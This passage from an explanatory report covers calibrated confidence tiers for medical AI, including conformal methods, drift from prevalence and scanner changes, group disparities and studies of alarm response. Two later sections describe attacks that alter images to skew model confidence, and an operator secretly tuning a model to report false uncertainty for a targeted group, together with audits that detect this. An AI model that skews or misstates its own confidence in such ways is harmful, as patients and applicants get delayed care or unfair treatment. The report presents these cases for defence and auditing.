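3. Calculate how likely it would be to see so few errors if the true rate were exactly 5%. This is the p-value.
4. Start with the strictest threshold and accept each one in turn while its p-value is at most 10%. Stop at the first failure.
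5. Use any accepted threshold, normally the one that answers the most cases.

Here is a made-up example with four thresholds.

| Confidence needed for green | Green cases | Errors | Observed error rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60 | 0 | 0% | 4.6% |
| 95% | 120 | 2 | 1.7% | 5.7% |
| 90% | 200 | 6 | 3.0% | 12.4% |
| 85% | 300 | 8 | 2.7% | 3.4% |

The developer accepts the 99% and 95% thresholds, stops at 90%, and sets the green threshold at 95%. The observed error rate at 90% was 3%, but six errors in 200 cases are not strong enough evidence that the true rate is below 5%. The 85% threshold would have passed on its own, but the developer stops before testing it.

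Because the procedure stops at the first failure, the developer can test every threshold at the full 10% level. The procedure can approve a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which happens at most 10% of the time. With a Bonferroni correction, the developer could test the thresholds in any order but would have to divide the 10% by the number of thresholds. In this example, each p-value would then have to be at most 2.5%, and no threshold would pass.

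Testing every threshold at the full level and keeping the loosest one that passes, which here would be 85%, can exceed the error limit more often than allowed. Sesia and Svetnik tried this with simulated outcomes for patients with advanced lung cancer. They wanted a low-risk group in which at most 10% of patients had an event, and allowed a 10% chance of exceeding that limit. For events within three months, this method exceeded the limit about 19% of the time. At every time horizon they examined, Learn-then-Test exceeded the limit no more often than allowed, but it selected fewer patients.

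### Conformal triage for head scans

A neuroradiologist designed the Boston rule by hand. Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment*, tested it on two collections of head scans from the same hospital. Of the scans it flagged, 92% were truly abnormal in one collection but only 70% in the other. A radiologist who had learned to trust the label from the first collection would have met nearly four times as many false alarms per flagged scan in the second, even though the software was the same.

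Conformal triage replaces the fixed cut-offs with ones calculated from recent local scans. The software combines the slice probabilities into one score for the whole scan. It then lowers the "high-risk" threshold step by step, as in Learn-then-Test, while the upper bound on the share of false alarms stays within the chosen limit. It finds the "low-risk" threshold the same way from the other end of the scale, and abstains on scans between the two thresholds. The hospital doesn't have to retrain the detector or know how it works.

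The team calibrated the method on 3,000 of the 9,122 scans in the larger collection. A single cut-off with a negative predictive value of 95% would have produced 233 false positives, or 45% of the scans it flagged. Conformal triage produced 8 false positives, or 5% of those it flagged, and abstained on 14% of scans.

That is a large improvement, but part of it comes from flagging fewer patients. The percentages imply that flagged scans fell from about 520 to 160, and true positives among them from about 285 to 150. The other abnormal scans must have ended up in the uncertain or low-risk group. The 14% is also in doubt. Angelopoulos and colleagues report it for targets of 90% positive and 95% negative predictive value, but their results table for the larger collection gives 4.8% for that setting. The table for the smaller collection gives 13.9%, with both targets at 95%.

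The negative guarantee failed on the smaller collection. The target negative predictive value was 95%, but the actual value was between 87% and 94%, depending on how the software combined the slices. At 87%, the low-risk tier has an error rate of 13%, more than twice the 5% that the hospital agreed to.

Angelopoulos and colleagues trace the failure to the labels. A neuroradiologist with over 30 years of experience had scrutinised all 827 scans in the smaller collection. For the larger one, a program had extracted the labels from the text of ordinary radiology reports, and a senior neuroradiologist had checked them. If the original report missed an abnormality, the scan probably counted as negative, so the low-risk tier appeared to contain fewer abnormal scans than it did. The guarantee also did not formally apply to the smaller collection, because the calibration scans came from the larger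 one. But a hospital that calibrates on its own reports would still have the labelling problem with its own patients, and the statistics would not reveal it.

The method's displayed formula does not match its claim. The claim concerns predictive value, so it limits the share of wrong labels within each tier. The formula instead limits the share of wrong labels among patients with the same true condition, such as the share of truly normal scans that the software flags. The counts from the Boston series show how much these two error rates can differ.

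| Error | Share of the tier (the claim) | Share of answered scans with that true condition (the formula) |
|---|---|---|
| High-probability label, no abnormality | 9 of 103 (8.7%) | 9 of 695 (1.3%) |
| Low-probability label, abnormality present | 43 of 729 (5.9%) | 43 of 137 (31%) |

With a 5% limit on false alarms, the high-probability tier would meet the limit under the formula but exceed it under the claim. With a 10% limit on missed abnormalities, the low-probability tier would far exceed the limit under the formula, even though it would meet the limit as claimed. The calculation Angelopoulos and colleagues describe next does divide by the number of scans in each tier, so the mistake is probably only in the formula.

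### StratCP and the share of false calls

Learn-then-Test fixes a threshold in advance and applies it to every later patient. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* presents StratCP, which takes a whole group of new patients and selects those for whom a doctor could act on the model's answer. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong calls among the selected patients.

The software first computes a p-value for each new patient. In the basic form of this approach, which Sesia and Svetnik also use, it counts the calibration patients who scored at least as high as the new patient but for whom the call would have been wrong. It adds 1 and divides by the number of calibration patients plus 1. A small p-value means that wrong calls with such a high score are rare. The software then sorts the p-values and selects as many patients as it can under a limit that rises with the number selected.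 With 100 new patients and a 5% budget, it can select 40 if the 40th smallest p-value is at most 0.02 (5% × 40 ÷ 100).

StratCP defers the remaining patients and gives each a set of possible diagnoses. Deferred patients are harder cases than average, so StratCP calibrates their sets only on past patients whom the same rule would have deferred. It can also use clinical guidelines to favour sets of diagnoses that call for similar follow-up, which makes a set of three or four possibilities more useful to a doctor.

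The lab tested StratCP on eye images and on microscope slides of brain tumours. Most of the table compares StratCP with standard conformal prediction, where a patient counts as selected when the prediction set contains a single answer. Patient numbers are averages.

| Task and target | StratCP | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing 39 eye conditions, at most 5% wrong | 119.2 patients selected, 4.8% wrong | 97.5 selected, 4.0% wrong |
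| Finding a mutation in the tumour gene IDH, at most 5% wrong | 4.6% wrong | 9.6% wrong |
| Predicting survival of at least 18 months, at least 95% right | 36.6 selected, 95.4% right | 2.1 selected; simply taking the model's top answer was 77.7% right |

On the mutation task, standard conformal prediction made nearly twice as many errors as allowed among the patients on whom a doctor would have acted. Its 95% coverage guarantee applies to all patients together, including those whose prediction set contains both answers.

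Jin, Moon and Zitnik estimate in *From predictions to error-controlled decisions* that diagnosing the most common type of these tumours from the slide alone would save about $1,650 and 8.7 days of laboratory time per case. This assumes doctors would rely on the software's diagnosis and skip the genetic test. The team has not yet run a prospective trial, so nobody knows whether doctors would do this or how patients would fare.

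A false discovery rate is an average over many groups of patients, so it can hide a very high error rate when selections are rare. Sesia and Svetnik give an example with 100 groups. In 90 of them the software selects nobody, which counts as an error rate of 0%. In the other 10, every patient it selects has the event, which is an error rate of 100%. The average is 10%, so the software meets a 10% limit even though it was wrong about every patient it selected.

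Their remedy is to withhold all selections unless repeated resampling of the group shows at least a 90% chance of selecting somebody. They recommend Learn-then-Test when a hospital expects to select few patients. Otherwise, they consider controlling the false discovery rate a good choice, since it usually selects more patients. For a green tier that covers most of the caseload, the two methods are nearly equivalent.

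### What the guarantees leave out

All of these guarantees apply to groups of patients. A green tier with a 1% error rate could consist of 900 patients with a 0.1% risk and 100 with a 9.1% risk, all with the same label. Jin and colleagues describe StratCP as offering "per-patient error control", but a false discovery rate cannot provide that. Li and Yu more carefully state that their labels describe a decision rule or a subgroup, not an individual's risk.

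A guarantee for a whole group does not extend to each part of it. Li and Yu also tested their method on photographs of skin lesions, with a 5% limit on harmful recommendations for two serious cancers. The evidence supported a rate under 5% for both cancers together and for melanoma, which had 302 cases. The software made no errors on the 42 cases of squamous cell carcinoma, but with so few cases the upper bound on its error rate was still 21.6% after correction for multiple tests. As a single test, the bound would have been 6.9%, and supporting a claim of "under 5%" would have required 59 cases without an error.

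Li and Yu therefore certify the overall claim and refuse the one for squamous cell carcinoma. This is more honest than using the larger group's results to certify the smaller one, but it is hard to use at the bedside. A doctor who sees a green label doesn't yet know which cancer the patient has, so they can't tell whether the refused claim applies. Subgroups that staff can identify beforehand, such as those based on age or the reason for the scan, would be more practical, although each needs its own labelled cases.

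Every method here assumes that new patients come from the same population as the calibration cases. If the hospital buys a new scanner or receives a different mix of referrals, the guarantee no longer holds until staff have collected and labelled new cases.

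## How a well-calibrated tier goes wrong

A green label can become unsafe even after a hospital has carefully checked its tiers, because the patients, equipment or software may later change. The simplest change is in prevalence. Suppose software gives a green label to 4% of scans that show a bleed and 80% of scans that don't, and that these shares stay fixed.

| Among 10,000 scans | Prevalence 5% | Prevalence 20% |
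|---|---|---|
| Scans with a bleed | 500 | 2,000 |
| Green scans with a bleed | 20 | 80 |
| Green scans without a bleed | 7,600 | 6,400 |
| Green error rate | 0.26% (20 of 7,620) | 1.2% (80 of 6,480) |

The model is the same in both columns, but a green label is wrong nearly five times as often at the higher prevalence. Prevalence could rise like this if the hospital became its region's stroke centre and ambulances began bringing it the sickest patients.

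A green label divides the odds of a bleed by 20, because normal scans are 20 times as likely as bleeds to get one (80% against 4%). At 5% prevalence the odds fall from 1 to 19 to 1 to 380, and at 20% prevalence they fall from 1 to 4 to 1 to 80. If the hospital has promised an error rate under 1% for green labels, it can keep that promise until prevalence reaches about 17%.

The risk estimates behind the labels drift in the same way. A scan with a well-calibrated risk of 1% at the old prevalence would have a risk of about 4.6% at the new one. With the earlier losses of 100 for a miss and 1 for a review, releasing that scan now has an expected loss of 4.6, so the hospital should review it.

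A hospital can notice such a change before any outcomes arrive, because the share of green scans falls from 76% to 65%. It needs labelled cases to confirm the danger. Suppose a radiologist reads 400 randomly chosen green scans a month, and the hospital investigates if four or more show a bleed. This check would raise a false alarm in about 2% of months at the old error rate, and would detect the new rate in about 73% of months.

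This arithmetic assumes that only prevalence has changed. New referrals often include different kinds of bleeds as well, and the Geneva detector found only 38 of 65 purely subdural bleeds. The result is therefore a first estimate, which can be too optimistic.

### The lung-cancer release audit

The usual repair is to shift every predicted risk until the average matches the local prevalence. Li and colleagues examined how this affects the patients a system releases. One of their two lung-cancer models uses clinical information and the other uses scan measurements. Both were trained on data from 420 patients, 60% of whom had died within two years. In the audit cohort, only 28 of 123 (22.8%) had died within that time.

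The team divided the 123 patients at random into three sets, and repeated the whole procedure for 200 different divisions.

1. With the first 31 patients, they corrected for prevalence. They added one constant to the log-odds of every predicted risk, so that the average prediction matched the observed death rate.
2. With another 31, they set the conformal threshold for a 10% error limit.
3. With the remaining 61, they counted the patients whom the rule released (those whose set contained only "survives"), flagged or deferred.

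Human review includes both flagged and deferred patients, since an urgent flag also takes a clinician's time. The table shows the averages. A "pooled" rule sets one threshold from all the calibration patients, and a "separate" rule sets one threshold from those who died and another from those who survived.

| Rule | Clinical model: patients reviewed | Clinical model: deaths released | Scan model: patients reviewed | Scan model: deaths released |
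|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, no correction | 100% | 0% | 48% | 41% |
| Pooled, corrected | 43% | 39% | 48% | 41% |
| Separate | 96% | 1.7% | 98% | 1.9% |

With the clinical model, the correction cut the review workload by more than half, but the system now released 39% of the patients who later died. About 15% of released patients died within two years, compared with 22.8% of the whole cohort, so "release" hardly meant low risk. Results also varied greatly between divisions, and in the worst 5% of them the rule released at least 77% of the patients who died.

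Set coverage fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%. A hospital that watched only set coverage and workload would have seen a large drop in workload with almost no loss of coverage. The correction made no difference with the scan model, because the pooled rule was already releasing 41% of the cases that ended in death.

The team also tried a conformal method built for changes in prevalence. With the scan model, it sent only 8% of patients to review and released 85% of those who died. Such methods assume that the two populations differ only in how common the event is, but patients from two cohorts can differ in many other ways.

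### What 90% set coverage guarantees for the patients who die

The pooled rule did not break its guarantee. With 90% set coverage, the prediction set can miss the truth for 10 patients in every 100. At 22.8% prevalence, 22.8 of those 100 patients die. In the worst case all 10 errors fall on them, which leaves 12.8 whose sets contain "dies", or 56%. The general formula is

guaranteed set coverage among event cases = 1 − (error limit ÷ prevalence),

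or zero if the result is negative. The clinical model's measured figure after correction was 61%, not far above this floor.

The guaranteed minimum coverage for event cases drops quickly as the event becomes rarer. At a prevalence of 10% or less, 90% overall set coverage guarantees nothing for these cases. If 5% of head scans show a bleed, the hospital would need overall set coverage of 99.5% to guarantee that the sets include "bleed" for 90% of those scans.

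Separate calibration avoids this problem, but it needs at least nine past deaths at a 10% error limit. Suppose the hospital has only eight. The strictest boundary it can draw from them is to release only patients whose predicted risk is below the lowest of the eight. When a ninth patient who will die arrives, there is a 1 in 9 chance that this patient has the lowest predicted risk of all nine and goes home. That 11% chance is over the limit, so the software includes "dies" in every set and releases nobody. With nine past deaths, the chance is 1 in 10, which just meets the limit.

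A calibration set of 31 patients contained seven deaths on average, and eight or fewer in 77% of the random divisions. The table's last row therefore shows few deaths released mostly because nearly everyone was sent to review. Li and colleagues treat this as a sign that the hospital has too few labelled deaths and do not count it as successful automation.

Adding calibration patients helped only up to a point. With 61, almost every division had at least nine deaths, but the rule still sent 85% of patients to review and released 7% of the patients who died. This is partly because there were so few deaths. With nine to 18 past deaths, the one with the lowest predicted risk still sets the boundary. The clinical model's low AUC of 0.689 probably contributed too. Moving patients into calibration also left fewer for testing the result.

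At this cohort's prevalence, a hospital would need 55 labelled patients to have a 90% chance of at least nine deaths among them. At 5% prevalence it would need about 260.

The audit covers 28 deaths in one retrospective cohort, and the 200 divisions reuse the same patients. It excludes people with incomplete records, and the releases were hypothetical. The 39% could be very different elsewhere. The 56% floor and the minimum of nine follow from the method, so they apply to any hospital with the same prevalence and error limit.

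### Groups that a green tier serves badly

A tier can also have an acceptable error rate overall but a much higher one for some groups of patients. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that abstention often widens this gap, even though the system declines the cases it is least confident about.

One of the five datasets contains 156,848 chest X-rays, which a model checks for fluid around the lung. Doctors commonly treat this condition with a chest tube, so many X-rays with fluid also show a tube, and a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, who matter most because many of them have not been diagnosed or treated. The missing tube can make the model confident that there is no fluid, so a rule that declines low-confidence cases does not catch these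 errors.

Average accuracy rose with abstention on all five datasets. The group with the lowest accuracy did much less well:

- On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to identify hair colour, its accuracy fell as the model abstained more.
- On the chest X-rays and two other datasets, its accuracy rose at some levels of abstention and fell at others.
- On a language task, answering only the more confident half of the cases raised its accuracy from 65% to 75%. The next-worst group went from 77% to 95%, so the gap grew although both groups gained.

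Jones and colleagues also prove a result that explains the pattern. If a model's confidence within a group follows a symmetric, roughly bell-shaped distribution, abstaining more raises accuracy for that group when the model is right on more than half of its cases and lowers it when the model is right on fewer than half, because in that case the confident answers are the most likely to be wrong.

Training the models to do as well as possible on their worst group largely solved the problem. This requires group labels in the training data, and a hospital may not have recorded the relevant feature. The models are old, and a better one may rely less on such shortcuts. But a hospital still can't use the green tier's average error rate to tell whether its own software relies less on them.

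### Separate thresholds for each group

If staff know which group a patient belongs to, they can set a separate conformal threshold for each group. Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging*, using 16,577 photographs of 114 skin conditions and one threshold for each of six skin types. The software returns a list of possible conditions that should include the right one 90% of the time.

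The separate thresholds made set coverage slightly more equal. The team's measure of disparity between skin types fell from 0.026 to 0.024 with one method and from 0.026 to 0.022 with another. But the gap in list length grew from 3.5 to 9.7 with the first method and from 3.6 to 9.1 with the second. People with the lightest and the darkest skin got longer lists. The darkest skin type made up only about 4% of the photographs, and malignant conditions were more common on light skin.

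Lu and colleagues reasonably see the longer lists as an accurate reflection of greater uncertainty. In a tiered system, though, a long list puts a case in the amber tier. Groups with equal error rates would then have unequal waiting times, and the patients who waited longest would include those from the group the developers had photographed least. More labelled cases from that group would address the cause.

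### Hiding predictions that are probably wrong

A hospital might instead hide predictions that look unreliable, hoping to protect the groups for whom the model works badly. This could backfire if the software learned to withhold predictions for those same groups. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, simulated this approach with emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center and from MIMIC, a public database from a Boston hospital. A model predicted at triage whether a patient would die or need intensive care, and at discharge whether the patient would return within 30 days. A second "auditor" model hid predictions that were likely to be wrong or highly uncertain.

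The table gives the AUC for each arrangement. The last column takes the best of three suppression rules.

| Task | AI alone | Clinicians alone | All predictions shown | Some predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
| Triage, MIMIC | 0.881 | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
| Discharge, MIMIC | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.917 |

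Showing every prediction worked better than hiding some when the model was better than the clinicians. When the clinicians were better, hiding some was much safer than showing them all, though on the MIMIC data the clinicians did best with no AI at all. A hospital therefore needs to know whether the model or its clinicians are better at the task before it decides which predictions to hide.

The team measured fairness by comparing detection and false-alarm rates across race, age and gender. With this model, hiding some predictions was often fairer than showing them all, and the team did not find that it withheld help from particular groups, which had been a concern. But when clinicians were more accurate than the model, their decisions without it were either fairer than their decisions with some predictions hidden or not measurably different.

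Only simulated clinicians saw these predictions. They always accepted a warning about an older or sicker patient, accepted one in five of the other warnings, and ignored every prediction that a patient was safer than they had thought. False reassurance could therefore do no harm in the simulation, although it is the main danger of a green label. Brown and colleagues call for a trial that compares showing all, some or none of the predictions.

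### New scanners

New equipment can change a model's scores even when the patients stay the same. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a commercial cancer detector on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used three makes of machine. The software scores each mammogram from 0 to 100. The best single threshold was 23, and the team then looked for the best threshold for each machine.

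| Machine | Median score | Cancers flagged at 23 | Own threshold | Cancers flagged at own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 10 | 67 of 74 (91%) | 37 | 65 of 74 (88%) |
| GE | 8 | 19 of 21 (90%) | 30 | 19 of 21 (90%) |
| Philips | 3 | 23 of 35 (66%) | 16 | 27 of 35 (77%) |

With the shared threshold, the software missed a third of the cancers in images from the Philips machine. Differences between the women do not seem to explain this, since Philips scores were still about 10 points lower after the team adjusted for age, breast density and medical history. According to the manufacturer, most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, so the software was probably trained on too few from Philips. It was nevertheless licensed for Philips machines too, and the programme's radiologists did not know about the difference at first.

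If unflagged mammograms counted as green, the green tier's error rate would have been little use as a warning. About 1 in 460 unflagged Philips mammograms had a cancer, which seems safe on its own but is much higher than the Siemens rate of about 1 in 1,300. When a disease is this rare, a hospital also has to track the share of cancers the software misses on each machine.

Separate thresholds cut the share of flagged mammograms from 18.6% to 12.7% overall, but the software still missed nearly a quarter of the cancers on the Philips machine. Blum and colleagues conclude that a programme may have to stop using the software on some machines. The Philips figures are based on 35 cancers, and the team chose and tested the thresholds on the same mammograms, so performance on new patients could be worse.

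The difference in scores was detectable earlier than the missed cancers. A hospital can see within days, without any diagnoses, that the median score is 3 on one machine and 10 on another. It can make this comparison whenever it installs a scanner, and keep the tiers switched off on that scanner until it has enough local labelled cases to test them.

Running software on live cases without letting it affect care can reveal the same problem. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography software in Britain's National Health Service. The software did well on 115,973 past mammograms from five screening services. When it then ran on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, the data had shifted enough that the thresholds needed recalibrating.

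### Changed practice

Scores can look normal while their meaning changes. If a new drug halves the two-year death rate from lung cancer, a model trained on patients treated before the drug will put too many people in the red tier. If doctors begin to order head scans after milder falls, a smaller share of scanned patients will have an injury, so a larger share of alerts will be false. If nurses start to measure breathing rate only in patients who worry them, a missing value that used to mean little becomes a sign of good health.

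The software can also change the medical practice it depends on. A warning may lead to treatment that prevents the predicted death, and the record will then show a false alarm. Brown and colleagues note a similar problem with triage, where a patient given an urgent score may be treated quickly and recover, which makes the score look wrong. A hospital that recalibrated the software on such records would train it to stop giving warnings that work.

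Score distributions help little here. Staff need to record why each patient was referred and what treatment followed, and check the tier error rates separately for each of the main reasons for referral. Someone also has to tell the software's maintainers when a guideline or drug changes, because no statistic will show the change as early.

### Silent model updates

A threshold is set for one version of one model. Blum and colleagues warn that updates to the mammography equipment or the AI can affect the results. Even an update that makes a model more accurate can make its tiers unreliable if the new version's scores are distributed differently. If an update lowered the scores from the Swiss Siemens machines to the level of the Philips ones, a threshold of 37 would miss more than half of the cancers that the radiologists had found.

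Hosted language models carry the same risk, because the provider can change the model without the hospital installing anything. In Boie and colleagues' test, GPT-4o's calibration gap was about twice as large as GPT-5's, so a threshold tuned for one model would not suit the other.

To catch this, a hospital can keep a fixed set of cases with known outcomes and run them through the software regularly and before every announced update. Because the cases have not changed, any difference in the scores must come from the software. If scores move across a threshold, the hospital has to recalibrate before it uses the new version. Its contract should require the vendor to announce updates and to keep the old version running until the hospital has finished.

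Any model that decides which predictions to hide needs the same care. Brown and colleagues point out that an auditing model may stop catching the main model's errors if nobody updates it. By then, users may have learned to trust any prediction that still appears on the screen.

### Inputs altered to change the confidence

All of these changes happen by accident, but someone could also interfere on purpose. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) showed that tiny alterations to an image can make a model less confident when it is right and more confident when it is wrong, without changing its answer. In one test, accuracy stayed at 78%, but the 20% of answers with the highest confidence, which a green tier based on that score would include, were nearly all wrong.

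That result was for an attacker with full access to the model. The alterations also worked, but less well, for an attacker who could only submit images and see the predicted labels. In both cases the attacker had to change the images before the model received them, and had to know or guess the right answers.

Every type of confidence score in the study was vulnerable, including disagreement between the networks in an ensemble. Larger ensembles were more resistant than smaller ones, and even the smallest was more resistant than a single network. Training a model on manipulated images, a common defence, gave little protection.

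The study tested 2021 networks on everyday photographs, so we can infer little from its exact figures about a modern bleed detector. It does show that monitoring overall accuracy cannot detect this kind of interference, though checking each tier's error rate can if somebody labels a sample of the altered cases. A hospital can also protect images between the scanner and the software, for example by having the scanner digitally sign each one so that the software can reject any altered afterwards.

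An attacker may prefer to make the software abstain too often. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Lorenz and colleagues (2023) in which corrupted training data made a system hand many of its inputs to a fallback, such as a human. In a hospital with few reviewers, the extra cases would delay review for the patients who need it.

### An operator who makes the model falsely uncertain

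Rabanser and colleagues study deliberate misuse by the organisation that runs the model. In their example, a lender wants to avoid certain applicants, but rejecting them openly could attract a regulator's attention. The lender instead adjusts its model to report low confidence for them and sends them into a long review that many will abandon. A clinic or an insurer could delay expensive patients in the same way while appearing cautious.

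An operator needs full control of the model to lower its confidence for a chosen group, and operators normally have that control. In a test on loan data, researchers lowered the model's confidence for applicants under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a home-improvement loan, about 2% of all applicants. An audit of accuracy would have missed the change, because overall accuracy was 91.7% before it and 91.8% after, and the model was still right on 94% of the targeted applicants.

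The manipulation shows up in calibration, because the model is right far more often than its stated confidence implies. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose only from 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points because few applicants were affected, but the gap was 11 points in the confidence range where the targeted applicants ended up. The proposed audit therefore checks each range separately.

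A dishonest operator could show the auditor a different model or invent the scores. To prevent this, Rabanser and colleagues use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The operator first commits to one model, then proves that this model produced the scores for the auditor's test cases and that the gap in every range is below an agreed limit. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

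The proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the loan model. For a larger model that estimates age from photographs of faces, the team reported 333 seconds per image on a laptop, so an audit with 3,000 images would take more than 11 days. The manipulation also stays hidden if the auditor doesn't think to include enough people from the targeted group in the test cases. Poor calibration can have innocent causes too, so a failed audit is a reason to investigate and does not prove intent.

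A hospital can check its own software more simply if it records the answers the software withheld. If those answers turn out right much more often for one group of patients than for others, the software is abstaining too readily for that group. Those patients wait longer whether the cause is malice or a shortage of training data, so the hospital should correct the problem.

Neither paper reports a real clinical case of such manipulation. Galil and El-Yaniv worked with public photographs, and the lender in the other paper is hypothetical. The lack of a case in these papers is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because a falsely uncertain model looks cautious to anyone who has not checked its calibration for each group.

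## How people respond to alarms with more than two stages

A confidence tier protects nobody if people stop acting on it, even if its error rate is known and stable. Psychologists have mostly studied this problem in factory and aircraft alarms, where operators often have to respond before they can find out whether the danger is real.

Designers usually set alarm thresholds low so that they miss few real events. When such events are rare, most alerts from a low threshold are false, even with a good detector. Operators learn to respond slowly to these alarms or ignore them, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

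Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed likelihood alarm systems as a remedy in *Likelihood alarm displays* (1988). These systems have more than two stages, each signalling a different probability that the danger is real. The most common design keeps the low threshold but splits the alerts above it into yellow warnings, which are often false, and red alarms, which are usually true. In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that this might help because a yellow light only means that there might be a problem, so a harmless case discredits the system less than a false red alarm, which looks like a mistake. They note that the 1988 experiment had only four participants.

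### Compliance, reliance and matching

Compliance means acting when an alarm goes off, and reliance means not acting when it is silent. Compliance depends mainly on how often alarms are correct (the positive predictive value), and reliance on how often silence is correct (the negative predictive value). Some studies have found that false alarms reduce both.

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) studied how people respond to alarms in a simulated control room. In the first experiment, 56 students calculated orders for chemicals while an alarm checked containers of finished product. A green light meant that a container was fine and a red light that it was faulty, and the students had no other information about it. All five groups had the same detector, but faults were more common for some groups, so red lights were right 10%,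 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. By the second half of the experiment, the 10% group responded to about 16% of red lights, and the 70% and 90% groups responded to almost all of them.

Students used different strategies within these averages. Of the 35 students whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored at least 90% of the alarms, 16 answered some and ignored others, and 3 answered nearly all. Ignoring or answering almost every alarm is called extreme responding. The students who answered only some alarms came close to probability matching, which means answering alarms at about the rate that they are true.

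Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms wastes effort when the user can't tell a true alarm from a false one. Suppose 30% of alarms are true and the user answers 30% of all alarms at random. The user is right 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), but would be right 70% of the time by ignoring every alarm. Ignoring every alarm misses every fault, though, while matching misses 70% of them.

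People's stated trust in an alarm is a poor predictor of how they respond to it. Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, report on what appear to be the same 56 students. The more often students thought an alarm was right, the more often they responded to it (a correlation of 0.65), and stated trust did not account for the link. Students trusted the alarm that was right half the time least, although they responded to it far more often than to the one that was right 10% of the time.

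### Two, three and four stages

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) used the same simulated plant to test whether more stages help. Forty-four master's students worked with an alarm that had two, three or four stages. Each student handled 100 containers, 30 of them faulty, while also calculating orders. The three alarms had equally good detectors and the same lowest threshold, so each raised 68 alerts and showed 32 green lights. The students had five seconds to click "repair" or let the container pass, and they could not check the alarm.

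The students knew how reliable the system was. Each had practised on 100 containers, with a sound after every mistake, and the researchers had then told them how often each light was right. The table shows their average responses. The number of faulty containers is calculated from the predictive value of each light.

| Alarm | Light | Alerts | Faulty containers among them | Alerts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
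| Two stages | Red | 68 | 29 | 38 |
| Three stages | Red | 16 | 14 | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 15 | 12 |
| Four stages | Red | 16 | 14 | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 9 | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 6 | 1 |

People made fewer wrong decisions with three stages than with two, and fewer still with four, because they made fewer unnecessary repairs. The three alarms did not differ significantly in how many faulty containers people let through or how many orders they completed.

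Users of the three-stage alarm still missed faults because the cry-wolf effect had moved from the red lights to the yellow ones. They answered every red light but only 12 of the 52 yellow lights, and about 15 of the 30 faulty containers were behind yellow lights. If they chose those 12 at random, they would have caught three or four of the 15 faults. Altogether they would have repaired about 17 faulty containers, compared with about 16 for users of the two-stage alarm.

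Because users could not tell true alerts from false ones of the same colour, the response counts also give a rough estimate of each kind of error. The last column shows the fewest errors a perfectly rational user could expect.

| Alarm | Unnecessary repairs | Faults missed despite an alert | Fewest possible errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages | 22 | 13 | 29 |
| Three stages | 11 | 12 | 17 |
| Four stages | 9 | 9 | 17 |

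The drop from 12 or 13 misses to 9 might be real, since groups of about 15 people are too small to rule it out. The last column is more surprising, because a fourth stage could not have helped a perfect user. Every error carried the same two-point penalty, so the best policy was to repair a container only if the alert was more likely to be right than wrong. That meant ignoring a two-stage alarm completely, and answering red and ignoring yellow when there were three or four stages. Amber alerts were right exactly half the time, so answering them made no difference. The fourth stage helped real users because they almost entirely stopped answering the least reliable yellow lights, where most of their effort would have been wasted.

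### A stricter alarm with two stages

Wiczorek and colleagues noticed that users of the four-stage alarm responded to most red and amber lights and treated yellow much like green. These users may have reduced the four stages to two, act or don't act, with the dividing line between yellow and amber. If so, an ordinary two-stage alarm with its threshold at that line should work just as well.

In *Do we really need more stages?*, Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) tested this with 60 students and the same task. They compared the three earlier alarms with a stricter two-stage alarm, which showed red only when the four-stage alarm would have shown amber or red. Its red lights were right 69% of the time, versus 43% for the original two-stage alarm.

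Users of the strict alarm missed significantly fewer faults than users of any other alarm, even though it was designed to overlook more of them. By the counts from the earlier experiment, the strict alarm would have shown green for about 7 of the 30 faulty containers. The original alarm would have shown green for only one, but its users missed about 13 more because they ignored so many red lights. Users of the strict alarm all had the same number of misses and the same number of unnecessary repairs as one another, because they all acted on the red lights and not on the green ones. The difference between the groups in unnecessary repairs fell just short of statistical significance.

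The results partly support the idea that people treat the stages as only two. Of the 14 students with the four-stage alarm, 10 ignored at least 90% of yellow lights, but only half answered at least 90% of amber ones, so some students still treated amber differently from red. The four-stage alarm led to better decisions overall than the original two-stage one. The three-stage alarm's advantage was not significant this time.

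Adding a fifth stage to an alarm seems to achieve little. In Balaud and Manzey's *The more the better?* (2015), 48 participants made more correct decisions with four or five stages than with three, but five were no better than four.

Zirk and colleagues do not expect designers to adopt the strict alarm widely, since a manufacturer could be held responsible for a danger its alarm missed. They see four stages as a compromise. They also suggest that strict thresholds may suit medicine better than most fields, because a patient's condition often worsens gradually, so a strict alarm would go off later rather than not at all. That could be true of a slow infection, but with a single head scan the software has only one chance to flag a bleed.

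### When users can check the alarm

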